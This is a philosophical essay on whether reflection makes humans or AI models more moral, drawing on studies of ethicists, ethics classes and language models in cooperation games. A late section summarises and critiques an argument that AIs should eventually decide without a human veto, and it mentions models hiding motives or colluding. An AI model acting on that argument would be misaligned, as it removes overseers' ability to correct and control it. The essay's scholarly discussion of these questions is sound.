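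If that explanation is correct, it counts against the hope of making Patrick good by improving his understanding of others. But the study is weak evidence for that explanation. The researchers did not assign the men to treatment at random, the patients had little choice about taking part, and few therapists today would treat anyone this way. Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013) say the belief that therapy makes psychopaths worse rests mainly on one study with limited methods. The review that Palo Alto University summarises goes further, calling the view that psychopaths are untreatable "clinical lore". It cites several reviews that found psychopaths benefit from rehabilitation much as other offenders do.

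The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin has had more encouraging results. It opened in 1995 for boys whom the state's juvenile prisons could not control. Punishment had tended to make these boys more defiant, which led to more punishment. Staff at Mendota try to break this cycle by continuing treatment even when a boy behaves badly and by letting him earn privileges each day for behaving well. In 2006 Michael Caldwell and colleagues reported on 141 boys with marked psychopathic traits. In the two years after release, those who had received the usual treatment elsewhere were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence as those from Mendota. The boys were not assigned at random here either, but the difference remained after the researchers tried to adjust for this.

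So even very callous boys can learn to behave better, which matters a great deal to the people they would have hurt. But researchers can't tell from arrests why a boy stopped hitting people. He may have worked out that violence does him more harm than good, as Hobbes would have advised. Or he may have behaved well at first to get a television in his room, then grown fond of a member of staff who didn't give up on him, and started to care whether he hurt people. That would fit Aristotle's view that people become good through habit, though reflection may have had little to do with the boy's improvement. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to see how he treats someone who can neither reward nor report him.

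## Does moral reflection change how people and AI models act?

If thinking about ethics makes people better, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) bring together 17 comparisons between ethicists and other philosophers, mostly in the United States. Some rely on surveys, but for others they looked up voting records, sent professors emails that seemed to come from undergraduates, and counted the cups that audiences left in conference rooms.

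Ethicists fell short of the expected standard in 20.8 per cent of about 8,500 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent of about 9,600. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of the emails and other philosophers 59 per cent. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries, though students may have taken them. The combined percentages could hide differences that cancel each other out. Schwitzgebel and Rust also acknowledge that they did not check whether ethicists speak more gently to their children.

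Leaving a cup behind is weak evidence of whether someone cares about strangers. The survey in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) is more useful because 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments reported both their opinions and their conduct.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
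| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but not clearly less likely to have eaten it the night before. On a secondary question, however, 27 per cent of ethicists said they never ate mammals, compared with 20 and 14 per cent in the other two groups. Ethicists also set a higher standard than the other groups for how much professors should give to charity. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust promised some professors a $10 donation to charity if they replied, the ethicists were no more likely to reply.

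One possible explanation, which Schwitzgebel and Rust call "inert discovery", is that people discover moral truths through reflection but don't act differently as a result. That would make many ethicists a little like Patrick. But the studies didn't follow anyone over time, so reflection may have changed how ethicists acted when they were students. Schwitzgebel also suggests that people mostly aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who concludes that everyone should give more may therefore keep giving as much as her colleagues do.

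Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019 and got similar results, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 368 professors in mainland China and found no difference between ethicists and the others on most issues. But only 8 per cent of the people they contacted replied, and the ethicists replied far more often than the rest, so the groups may not be comparable.

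### What a class on meat changed

Given these results, Schwitzgebel doubted that one ethics class would change what students did. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer thought it would, so the three tested it together. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports on 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for fifty minutes and could also watch a video. The others did the same with material on charity.

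About a week later, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who didn't know anyone would look at their receipts.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with a plan they had registered in advance. This time they had receipts for only 113 students who took the class, and compared them with 226 who didn't. The table shows what share of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat.

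| | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| 2020, charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2021, meat ethics | 51% | 42% |
| 2021, no class | 52% | 53% |

The change lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students eating slightly less meat, and hardly any became vegetarians. In the first study, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students might have been copying them. In the second, most were not, and meat purchases fell by about as much. Half the classes in the second study also watched a video of factory farms. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of all purchases among students who saw it, and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who only read and talked. The smaller drop is barely statistically significant.

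So a short period of moral reflection can probably change how people act, though neither study assigned students entirely at random. The first study also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group only 10 per cent of those who used it chose a meal without meat.

Students' opinions and purchases were only loosely connected. In the second study, the share of students who condemned eating factory-farmed meat rose from 37 to 54 per cent. But 20 per cent of later purchases by students who condemned it contained meat, compared with 26 per cent of purchases by the other students. Some students may have changed their habits without changing their opinions, perhaps because ham now made them feel slightly sick.

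Andrew Jalil and colleagues got similar results in 2020 with economics students who heard a talk on the climate and health effects of meat. In a longer follow-up published in 2023, they found a drop of 5.6 percentage points that lasted three years. But the students may have been thinking of their own health, so this result is weaker evidence about concern for others.

Rachels's argument also depends on the reader giving some weight to animal suffering. The moss-cataloguer could follow every step and still eat meat. *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a trial of animal-welfare pamphlets, suggests that existing attitudes matter. Across about 200,000 food purchases, the pamphlets had no lasting effect overall. But students who already called themselves vegetarians, or who said they were willing to make big changes to their lives, ate less meat for the rest of the term.

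### Arguments for giving to charity

Schwitzgebel also worked with the philosophers Christopher McVey and Joshua May to test whether arguments and stories make people more generous. Participants read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child whom a charity had helped, both, or a passage from a physics textbook. In most of the experiments, they then had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments* (2022) reports that the story was more effective than the argument at increasing donations. In an article for Nautilus, Schwitzgebel says that the stories raised donations and the arguments alone never did.

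He wondered whether he and his colleagues were just bad at writing arguments, so he helped to organise a contest for better ones. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* describes a collection of 90 arguments. In a study of 2,161 people, those who read one of the five most promising gave about $1 more, out of a possible $10, than those who read an unrelated text.

Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote one of the successful arguments. They explain that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind with trachoma, an eye infection. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, they argue, and a stranger's child must matter at least a thousandth as much. This is a good argument for the Patrick who loves his sister, because it starts from concern for a loved one, but not for the cataloguer, who has no such concern.

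Readers may also respond to such an argument without following it closely. In *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) found that a text with facts about a charity increased donations. They then changed the numbers so that the programme was highly effective in one version and did hardly any good in another. People gave about the same amount in response to both. They conclude that readers weren't treating the numbers as quantities.

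### Does deliberation make people selfish?

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that people are cooperative by instinct and become greedier when they deliberate. They had groups of four strangers play a public goods game. Each player received some money and decided how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A dollar in the fund returns only fifty cents to the person who gave it, so each player earns most by giving nothing, although everyone does better if all give than if none do. Players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than players who had to wait.

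In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the central experiment. Players under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. The original result reappeared only when the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limit. But this removed about two-thirds of the players under time pressure, and those who answered within ten seconds may differ from the others in many ways.

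In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined the results of 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants in total. They found that intuition slightly increased cooperation overall, but there was no clear effect once they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on their emotions. On average, then, a little extra thought doesn't seem to make people kinder or more selfish.

An average can hide opposite changes in different people. In 2018 Fadong Chen and Ian Krajbich had people repeatedly choose how to divide money with someone else. People who were already generous became more generous under time pressure and less generous when they had to wait. Selfish people became more selfish under time pressure and slightly less selfish when they had to wait. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that reflection could improve the selfish Patrick. But the delay lasted seconds, and Chen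 and Krajbich think that people under pressure fall back on their usual preference, while people with more time look more closely at the particular offer. So a selfish man who gives more after a delay may have noticed that giving would cost him little, and he may have had a little concern for others all along.

### Reasoning models in economic games

Language models seem to show a much larger effect. In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested them with a similar public goods game, in which a model could share all its points or keep them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning at length, shared in 96 per cent of trials, while o1, which reasons at length first, shared in 20 per cent. When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to reason in five or six steps, it shared about half as often. They saw a similar pattern in models from Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Groups with more reasoning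 models also earned less in repeated games.

Li and Shirado compared this with the "calculated greed" that Rand and his colleagues had reported in people. Since the human result hasn't held up, the resemblance may not mean much. A more ordinary explanation is that the reasoning models treated the game as a textbook exercise. No real person lost anything when o1 kept its points. The standard answer in a game theory course is to keep them, and developers train reasoning models on problems with standard answers.

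David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had groups of models repeatedly play a public goods game in which they could pay to punish those that didn't contribute. Some ordinary models sustained a high level of cooperation, while reasoning models such as o1 often failed to. Steffen Backmann and colleagues (2025) put similar games in a moral setting, where the profitable choice meant, for example, breaking an agreement. How often the models acted morally varied widely, and none did so consistently.

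What a model reasons about also affects how it acts. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues ran simulations in which language models played villagers who shared a lake and could ruin it by overfishing. Most of the models soon emptied the lake. They did better when a prompt told them what would happen if everyone caught as many fish as they did. This reasoning resembles Kant's and Singer's, but it could also work on a purely selfish fisherman, since he needs the lake too.

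These experiments show that more reasoning doesn't reliably produce kinder behavior. They all used models that companies have since replaced, so they don't measure how often today's models would cooperate.

### Tests of moral reasoning

Today's models are good at explaining what morality requires. The philosopher Seth Lazar reviews the evidence in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* and distinguishes between recognising reasons and being disposed to act on them. One test, MoReBench, contains 1,000 moral cases, and philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each. The best models met about 60 to 70 per cent of the criteria, by weight.

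Nobody knew what a person would score, because the philosophers had not analysed the cases under the same instructions, so that result may be less mediocre than it sounds. Lazar and a colleague gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. Scores rose as high as 89 per cent, and the models' criteria were often clearer than the philosophers'. Lazar concludes that models either can already reason well about short written cases or soon will.

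They do less well when tested on acting on such reasoning or applying it consistently. In one of his laboratory's studies, users asked for harmless help in getting around unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. xAI's Grok helped with almost everything, including many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart, though they didn't always do it well.

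In another study, researchers improved an outcome in seven steps and checked whether a model became steadily more likely to choose it over an alternative. The best models scored 70 to 80 per cent for consistency. GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, scored 10 per cent. Any settled preferences these models have therefore seem to come largely from that later training.

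A high score on MoReBench is therefore about as good a guide to behaviour as a high score on one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, and Patrick would do well on both. Lazar recognises this gap between moral reasoning and behaviour, and remarks that people who want to behave better don't usually start with a PhD in moral philosophy.

### Campolo's procedure and his trial with Claude

These tests use models that developers have already trained to behave well. Campolo, whose theory of wantons would have general reasoning produce moral motives, proposed in 2026 to begin with a model that has had no such training:

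1. Take a model that has only learned to predict text, or train a new one on data without moral philosophy or politics.
2. Train it to solve scientific and everyday problems by reasoning, but give it no moral dilemmas.
3. Ask it to make the best case that some things matter and the best case that good and bad are human inventions. It should then decide how to act, and suggest a change to itself that reflects both its conclusion and its reasoning.
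4. Make the change if it seems sensible, and repeat until further changes make little difference.

Campolo has not yet run the whole procedure. He tried the third step on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had earlier tried something similar to the third and fourth steps on Gemini 3, which then recommended a plant-based diet. Developers had already trained both models to behave well, so the trials left out the most important part of the proposal. Claude concluded that suffering really is bad and flourishing really is good, and that if nothing matters, little is lost by acting as though something does. It then wrote instructions for itself to use later, which stressed honesty and careful reasoning and warned against trusting moral intuitions too much.

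Claude also acknowledged that it had argued only that suffering is bad for the one who suffers, not that anyone else has a reason to prevent it. The moss-cataloguer refused to take the step from the first claim to the second when Gewirth's and Nagel's arguments required it. Campolo did not test whether Claude behaved differently afterwards.

He argues that training in good behaviour can't be the main explanation for such answers, because he gets similar ones from many models, including versions that others have modified to stop refusing requests. An uncensored Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gave much the same answer to the same prompt. But a model can stop refusing requests and keep everything else it learned. All these models also learned from enormous amounts of writing by people, most of whom think suffering is bad.

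Leaving philosophy and politics out of the training data would remove only a little of this material, because a model could still learn a good deal of concern for others from hospital dramas, letters to advice columns and reviews of car seats. In the fourth step, a person also decides which changes are sensible, and would probably ask the model to reconsider a conclusion that seemed absurd.

### When a model approves of its own values

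A trained model that is asked whether its values are good may judge them by those same values, a problem Campolo's procedure tries to avoid. Anthropic trains Claude using a document that describes the character and values it should have. In 2026 its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's behaviour, described what happened when someone asked the model whether it endorsed this training. The model replied that it was judging the document by values the document had given it, and said, "If any spec-trained model would endorse any spec, my endorsement is worthless."

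Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, provide some evidence that the worry is justified. They trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, each on answers that followed one of four sets of principles. Three sets came from consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics. The fourth, which drew on Aristotle's account of natural subordinates, told the model to accept its role and obey humans. They then asked each copy whether it would say, for example, that it always follows moral rules whatever the consequences.

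Each copy of the model tended to endorse the outlook of its own principles, even when its safety examples dealt only with harassment or only with illegal acts. The copies had therefore learned more than a list of correct answers. A few hundred examples could lead the same model to approve of either independence or obedience.

But Del Pinal and colleagues asked a weak model for quick reactions, and did not have the obedient copy reflect at length on whether obedience was good. A model's approval of its values would count for more if, after long reflection, it kept good values and gave up bad ones. If it approved of both, its approval would count for no more than a brainwashed person's approval of the values instilled in him.

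People face a milder version of the same problem. Virginia approves of kindness partly because kind people brought her up, but she can talk to people with a different upbringing, and sometimes she changes her mind. A company can give every copy of a model the same blind spot by training them all the same way.

### A test with a neutral agent

None of this research tests long reflection by an agent with no concern for others. The students spent about an hour on the ethics of eating meat, and most of them presumably disliked cruelty already. Ethicists reflect for decades, but few are likely to have started out indifferent to others. Companies train AI models on text written by millions of caring people, and usually train them to be considerate as well.

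Researchers couldn't decently remove a person's concern for others to see whether it grew back. They could come closer with small models in a simulated world:

1. Train many copies to pursue a neutral aim, such as completing a catalogue, without rewarding them for helping or harming anyone.
2. Give each copy chances to spare a simulated bystander some harm at a small cost to the catalogue, with no sign that anyone is watching. Keep the copies that won't pay this cost, and that won't pay to cause harm either.
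3. Divide these copies at random. Have one group reflect for a long time on whether its aims are worth having, and another spend as long on problems of classification. Give a third group moral arguments to read, but no time to reflect on them.
4. Let each copy revise its own instructions or training as it goes, and don't let anyone reject the revisions they dislike.
5. Repeat the second step with new bystanders who can't reward or punish the copy, and raise the cost. Ask for its moral opinions separately.

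If the copies that reflected on their aims began to pay and were still paying weeks later, while the other copies never started, reflection would have changed their conduct. If they merely gave better answers about ethics, they would have become more like Patrick. The researchers should also test cruel copies, because a method that makes neutral copies kind might only make cruel ones better at being cruel.

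Even after a good result, critics could object that reflection had revived something the copies learned from human writing. To check this, researchers could train new models on text with fewer and fewer expressions of sympathy. If the effect of reflection faded as the sympathy disappeared, Hume would have been right about these models. If it didn't, rationalists would have their first good evidence of an agent that reasoned its way into caring. The test would be hard to do well, since a model that knew nothing of sympathy might not understand much about people. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt that future models will develop a lasting sense of justice unless someone designs them to have one, but nobody has tested this yet.

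## Would reflection from different starting points converge?

Suppose researchers ran the experiment on neutral agents, and one copy that began with no concern for anyone came to care about strangers by reflecting. It would then matter whether copies with other aims did too. If agents with different values generally converge on concern for others, reflection can correct an amoral start, and even the cruel Patrick would come to resemble Virginia if he thought for long enough. If they diverge, what an agent becomes depends mainly on the values it started with, and anyone who brings up a child or builds a machine has to get those values right from the start.

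Moral rationalists predict convergence because they think a mistake in reasoning is a mistake no matter who makes it. Idealising subjectivists don't need convergence, but without it, helping the prisoners may be valuable for Virginia and worthless for Patrick. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires people's extrapolated wishes to agree about something. A follower of Hume could expect humans to converge because they share many motives, but wouldn't expect every possible mind to do so.

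*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two extremes. People with very similar values might end up far apart because small differences grow as they rethink their ideas, or people with very different values might end up close together because they had been looking at different sides of the same thing.

Patrick and Virginia already agree that helping would be right, so to converge they would also have to come to care about the same things. Nobody has been able to test for convergence by having thousands of different agents reflect for centuries and comparing the results. The nearest substitute is history, in which societies with very different customs have long argued about morality.

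### The case from moral progress

Michael Huemer, a moral realist philosopher, thinks history shows moral views converging on the truth. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he points out that no country was a real democracy by modern standards in 1800, and that about half now are. Slavery was once normal in much of the world and is now illegal everywhere. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In 1804 the sitting American vice president killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over an insult, which Huemer says would be unthinkable for respected men today.

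Huemer argues that all these changes fit one outlook, which treats people as equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless violence. The changes have gone in the same direction for centuries, in nearly every part of the world. Genes can't explain this, because the change was too fast. For example, racists did not start having fewer children in the 1960s, when the United States abolished its segregation laws. Huemer's explanation is that slavery really is unjust, and that people gradually overcame the biases that kept them from seeing it. He compares this with astronomy, where Egyptian and Japanese scientists now agree about the origin of the Earth although their ancestors told different stories.

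Other philosophers accept that there has been progress without explaining it in this way. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier, 2022) describes one of the main accounts, Philip Kitcher's. Kitcher thinks people invented morality to deal with "altruism failures", in which members of a group who usually help one another fail to do so. Rules improve when they deal with these failures better, and a moral claim is true if it states a rule that further progress would leave in place. On this account, societies with similar problems should end up with similar rules. But someone who lives alone doesn't have these problems, and a tyrant may not mind them, so reflection may not lead either of them to the same rules.

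Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that morality now extends beyond the function Kitcher gives it. Many people think that the suffering of animals matters, although animals don't belong to the group whose cooperation the rules were meant to protect. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution left human morality flexible enough for people to examine their norms and deliberately change them. They also think a person can call slavery wrong, and its abolition progress, without first settling whether moral realism is true. If they are right, human beings can widen their concern by reflecting, but it doesn't follow that they will, or that a mind with a different history could.

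### Ten questions that flip at random

All these accounts assume that the changes were improvements. In Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), a character called Subhan objects that if people measure progress by how closely the past agrees with them, even a random walk will look like progress.

Imagine a society with ten yes-or-no moral questions, such as whether one person may own another. In each generation, every answer has a one in ten chance of flipping, whatever anyone argues. An answer from t generations ago matches today's if it has since flipped an even number of times, which has probability (1 + 0.8^t)/2. On average, then, 5 + 5 × 0.8^t of the ten answers from that generation match today's.

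| Generations ago | Answers that match today's, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 10.0 |

Nobody in this society has learned anything, yet a historian there would see people give up one error after another, with the improvement speeding up towards the present, as Huemer says it has in real history. Ten generations later, another historian could tell the same story about a set of answers that shares only five or six with the current one. Someone from the distant past would see the same table as a record of decline.

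Yudkowsky mentions the reply that people don't have to treat their own views as the standard. He is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for example, and can imagine a later civilisation that rightly condemns his own for how it treated them. This shows that people mean more by "progress" than agreement with themselves, but, as he says, it doesn't show that any progress has happened.

### Telling progress from drift

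One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested counting reversals. In the random society, over ten generations, between three and four of the ten answers would never flip, about four would flip once, and between two and three would flip more than once. A society that was learning should change its mind and then mostly keep its new view. Attitudes to slavery fit this pattern fairly well. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848, but hardly any country would now consider bringing it back. Democracy fits less well, since many countries have adopted it and lost it again.

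Another test is whether opinions on separate issues change in the same direction. Huemer lists nine issues on which opinion has become more liberal, from war and torture to votes for women. If each had been equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the rest, the chance of all nine becoming more liberal would be 1 in 512. But campaigners against slavery and campaigners for women's rights borrowed each other's arguments, and countries copied or pressured one another. If the nine issues amount to only three independent changes, the chance is 1 in 8.

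Huemer also says it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest some in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. The growth of imprisonment has also caused enormous suffering. Huemer would probably not see Patrick's country, which locks up people for their politics, as progress either.

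Still, the changes Huemer describes are probably too orderly to be pure chance. Something has been moving people in a liberal direction, but the cause need not be that liberal views are true. To learn whether reflection caused the shift, we have to ask why people changed their minds.

### Argument, money and protest

People had argued against slavery long before anyone abolished it on a large scale. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants thinks abolitionists succeeded when they did partly because wage labour had become a practical alternative. In the United States, Lincoln freed most of the slaves as a measure to help win the Civil War. Many other countries gave up slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain. These changes could all happen without slaveholders coming to care about the people they had owned.

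Pressure can also change what people sincerely believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which had long endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under heavy pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The pressure came before the change in belief, though outsiders might think Mormons had converged on the common view through reflection.

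Argument did contribute. Campaigners asked why rights people already granted to some should stop at others, and many people found they had no good answer. This is the kind of reasoning Singer compares to an escalator. But slaves, workers and women also rebelled, went on strike and organised, and the people in power had to deal with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that chickens can't do this, though humans kill about 200 million of them a day. If protest caused most of the past progress, we should expect less progress for those who can't protest.

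Nobody knows precisely how to divide the credit, and any percentage would be less than a guess. But the pattern suggests that arguments spread best when accepting them requires little sacrifice or ignoring them has serious consequences.

 

This is weak evidence that reflection alone would change someone who gains from things as they are and has nothing to fear.

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, thinks that only a few people, many of them moral philosophers, try to correct their values by careful reasoning, and that most adopt whatever values win them status in their group. The journalist Will Storr, whom Dai quotes, reports that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in the United States were anonymous. If Storr is right that status is the motive, people with powerful AI advisers might use them to compete for status more effectively, and so exaggerate whatever their group happens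 to admire. Part of Dai fears many such futures more than human extinction.

One reader replied that philosophers also compete for status, but in a group that awards it for careful argument. This is probably true, so competition can sometimes reward good reasoning. The reader also thought that status affects only which values people profess, while their real values stay much the same. If so, much of the apparent convergence in history may be convergence in what people say, and the selfish Patrick would soon learn to say the same things because he wants status.

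### The convergent morality thesis

Historical evidence can't show what would happen under better conditions, so some people argue directly about where reflection leads. According to the convergent morality thesis, a "non-tiny fraction" of possible minds have extrapolated volitions that roughly agree with one another and with what we would end up thinking good. The writer who proposed the thesis on an online forum thinks it is about 75 per cent likely to be true, and is open to changing that figure.

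The argument starts with how people reflect. They often reach conclusions that they could have defended to their former selves, and they tend to move towards the views of clever people who have thought about a subject for longer. If the writer had to give someone control of the universe, he would care less about that person's present opinions than about whether they would work hard to find out what was right and then do it. This suggests that reflection, at least among people, leads towards particular conclusions.

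It might still lead only to shared rules. The writer imagines one society that values paperclips above everything and another that values staples. Both might forbid stealing, because theft gets in the way of making either, but they would go on wanting different things. Human morality may have begun similarly, as a set of rules that helped groups to survive and have children. The writer thinks people have since come to value more than that, and sees three possibilities:

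- Each person would end up with significantly different values (40 per cent).
- Many people would converge, but on something peculiar to humans (15 per cent).
- People would converge on something that some alien minds would reach too (45 per cent).

The writer gives convergence among humans alone the lowest figure because it would make human minds oddly similar to each other and very different from all others. Only the last possibility directly supports the thesis. The overall figure is higher than 45 per cent, presumably because the writer also counts a stranger route, in which minds that never meet predict one another and strike a sort of bargain to adopt a common aim.

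Critics of the thesis accept that people often agree after reflection but doubt that we can infer much about other minds from this. People have similar brains and similar needs for food, friends and approval, and they like to agree with those around them. If conformity explains their agreement, we shouldn't expect societies that have never been in contact to agree. Defenders can answer that different histories can lead to the same result, since camera-like eyes evolved separately in octopuses and in vertebrates. But both groups of animals gained by seeing well, and it isn't clear what a solitary superintelligence would gain by caring about anyone.

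The thesis could be true without applying to the moss-cataloguer. A non-tiny fraction of possible minds might include most of those that evolved in groups but almost none of those with a single fixed aim. Virginia and a kindly alien would then have much to discuss, but the cataloguer would be no closer to joining them.

In *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, a 2026 forum post, the writer expects new facts to settle most moral disagreements. If we understood consciousness, for instance, we might learn how to compare one creature's pain with another's. But the writer can't see how any fact could prove that other people's experiences matter, not just one's own. This is the claim Patrick needs to take to heart. The writer's greatest worry about the future is that most of those in control won't care to help others.

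### Why people might not converge

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge even under fairly good conditions. They ask for convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational, which means that most people with power would have to reach the right view of what makes the future good and want to bring about whatever is best because it is best. A man who helps the poor, and would keep doing so even if he learned that something else was better, doesn't have this motive.

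Moorhouse and MacAskill think present agreement is misleading. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who have gone only ten metres from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by five degrees will be less than a metre apart after ten metres, but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles.

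Even people who came to accept the same theory might want different futures. Two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If no moral facts fix the answers, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with different intuitions and ways of reflecting should agree on all of them. The order in which a person hears the arguments may also affect what they conclude, as it did for Patrick.

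If there are moral facts, people are more likely to agree about them but may not like them. Someone could learn what he ought to do and not be moved. If learning it were certain to move him, he might avoid learning it, as the selfish Patrick avoids news of the prisons. Superintelligent advisers wouldn't necessarily help, because people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a man buys his partner a birthday present even though he may suspect that after ages of reflection he would spend the money on someone needier.

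The amount billionaires give away doesn't suggest that self-interested people reliably become altruists once they have everything they want for themselves, even if some billionaires are saving money to give later. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. Billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

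These arguments are strongest against exact agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill need exact agreement because they think that people who are slightly wrong about what is valuable could lose most of what the future might contain. Virginia needs much less agreement than that. Walkers who end up nine miles apart may all be far from the prison, and people who disagree about the best possible experience could still agree that nobody should freeze in a cell. The doubts about motivation are more serious for her, since Patrick already has the right belief.

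### Agreement and bargaining

People whose values never converge can still make a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world is better for it. Similarly, people with ordinary values might keep the Milky Way, while those who want the greatest total happiness take the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A fairly small minority that cared about doing good might achieve a lot through such deals.

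But Bob still doesn't care about recycling for its own sake. Each side keeps its final aims in a bargain, whereas convergence requires at least one side to change them. The two can look identical from outside. Suppose Patrick signs a petition for the prisoners' release. If he signed because Virginia promised to fund his moss catalogue, he will lose interest when her money runs out, but if he has come to care about the prisoners, he will still want them released.

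The prisoners may not mind which it is, as long as they get out. Bargaining can help people who have nothing to trade if someone like Virginia will trade on their behalf. It works best with a man like the cataloguer, who doesn't care either way, and badly with the cruel Patrick, who can demand a lot in return for leaving people alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that threats could destroy much of the gains from moral trade, as the fanatics nearly destroyed CEV.

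### Letting reflective AIs decide

If humans are unlikely to reach the right values through reflection, perhaps AIs should do the reflecting for them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would study moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, rather than preserve the values of the present.

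Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want humans to keep a veto over AIs forever, and compares it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The argument is that every past society seems to have done terrible things that most of its members accepted, so ours probably does too, and that AIs could be kinder, cleverer and much quicker than people. People would often ignore good moral advice from an AI, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it.

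The handover would come only after people had strong evidence that the AIs were not hiding other motives. The AIs would also have to be very good at philosophy, have stable preferences that changed only for good reasons, and be willing to keep revising their values. They would have to prove themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. Humans could keep control of the solar system, and an early handover should be reversible.

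If the AIs found moral facts, they would act on them. If not, they would look for a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose that, after such reflection, half of humanity would want the greatest total welfare, 30 per cent would care mainly about people who will exist anyway, and 20 per cent would welcome new lives only if they were good enough. The AIs would decide as though these groups held seats in a parliament in those proportions. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible future, but that if nobody guided the future by moral values, it would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

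The proposal depends on convergence in two places. AIs that reflect well have to arrive at the moral truth and care about it in order to reach the best future. Governments might also require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before governments hand over power, to stop a company from building an AI that serves the company's own interests.

Agreement among those models would be less reassuring than it sounds, because their developers train them on much of the same human writing, often by similar methods, so they could share a mistake. Human agreement raises the same problem, since it may come from similar brains and a wish to fit in. The models' agreement might also be a compromise that achieves only part of each model's goals. Investigators could look for secret deals, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, but they would also need to know whether the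 models had reached the same values independently.

The best objection to the proposal is that nobody could tell whether the AIs had reflected well. We know that Carlsen plays better chess than a beginner because he wins, but ethics has no comparable test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about the questions the AI is supposed to answer. They might recognise a clever argument but be unable to tell whether its conclusion was true. Asking the AI whether it has found moral facts doesn't help much either, because an AI with mistaken values could sincerely say that it had.

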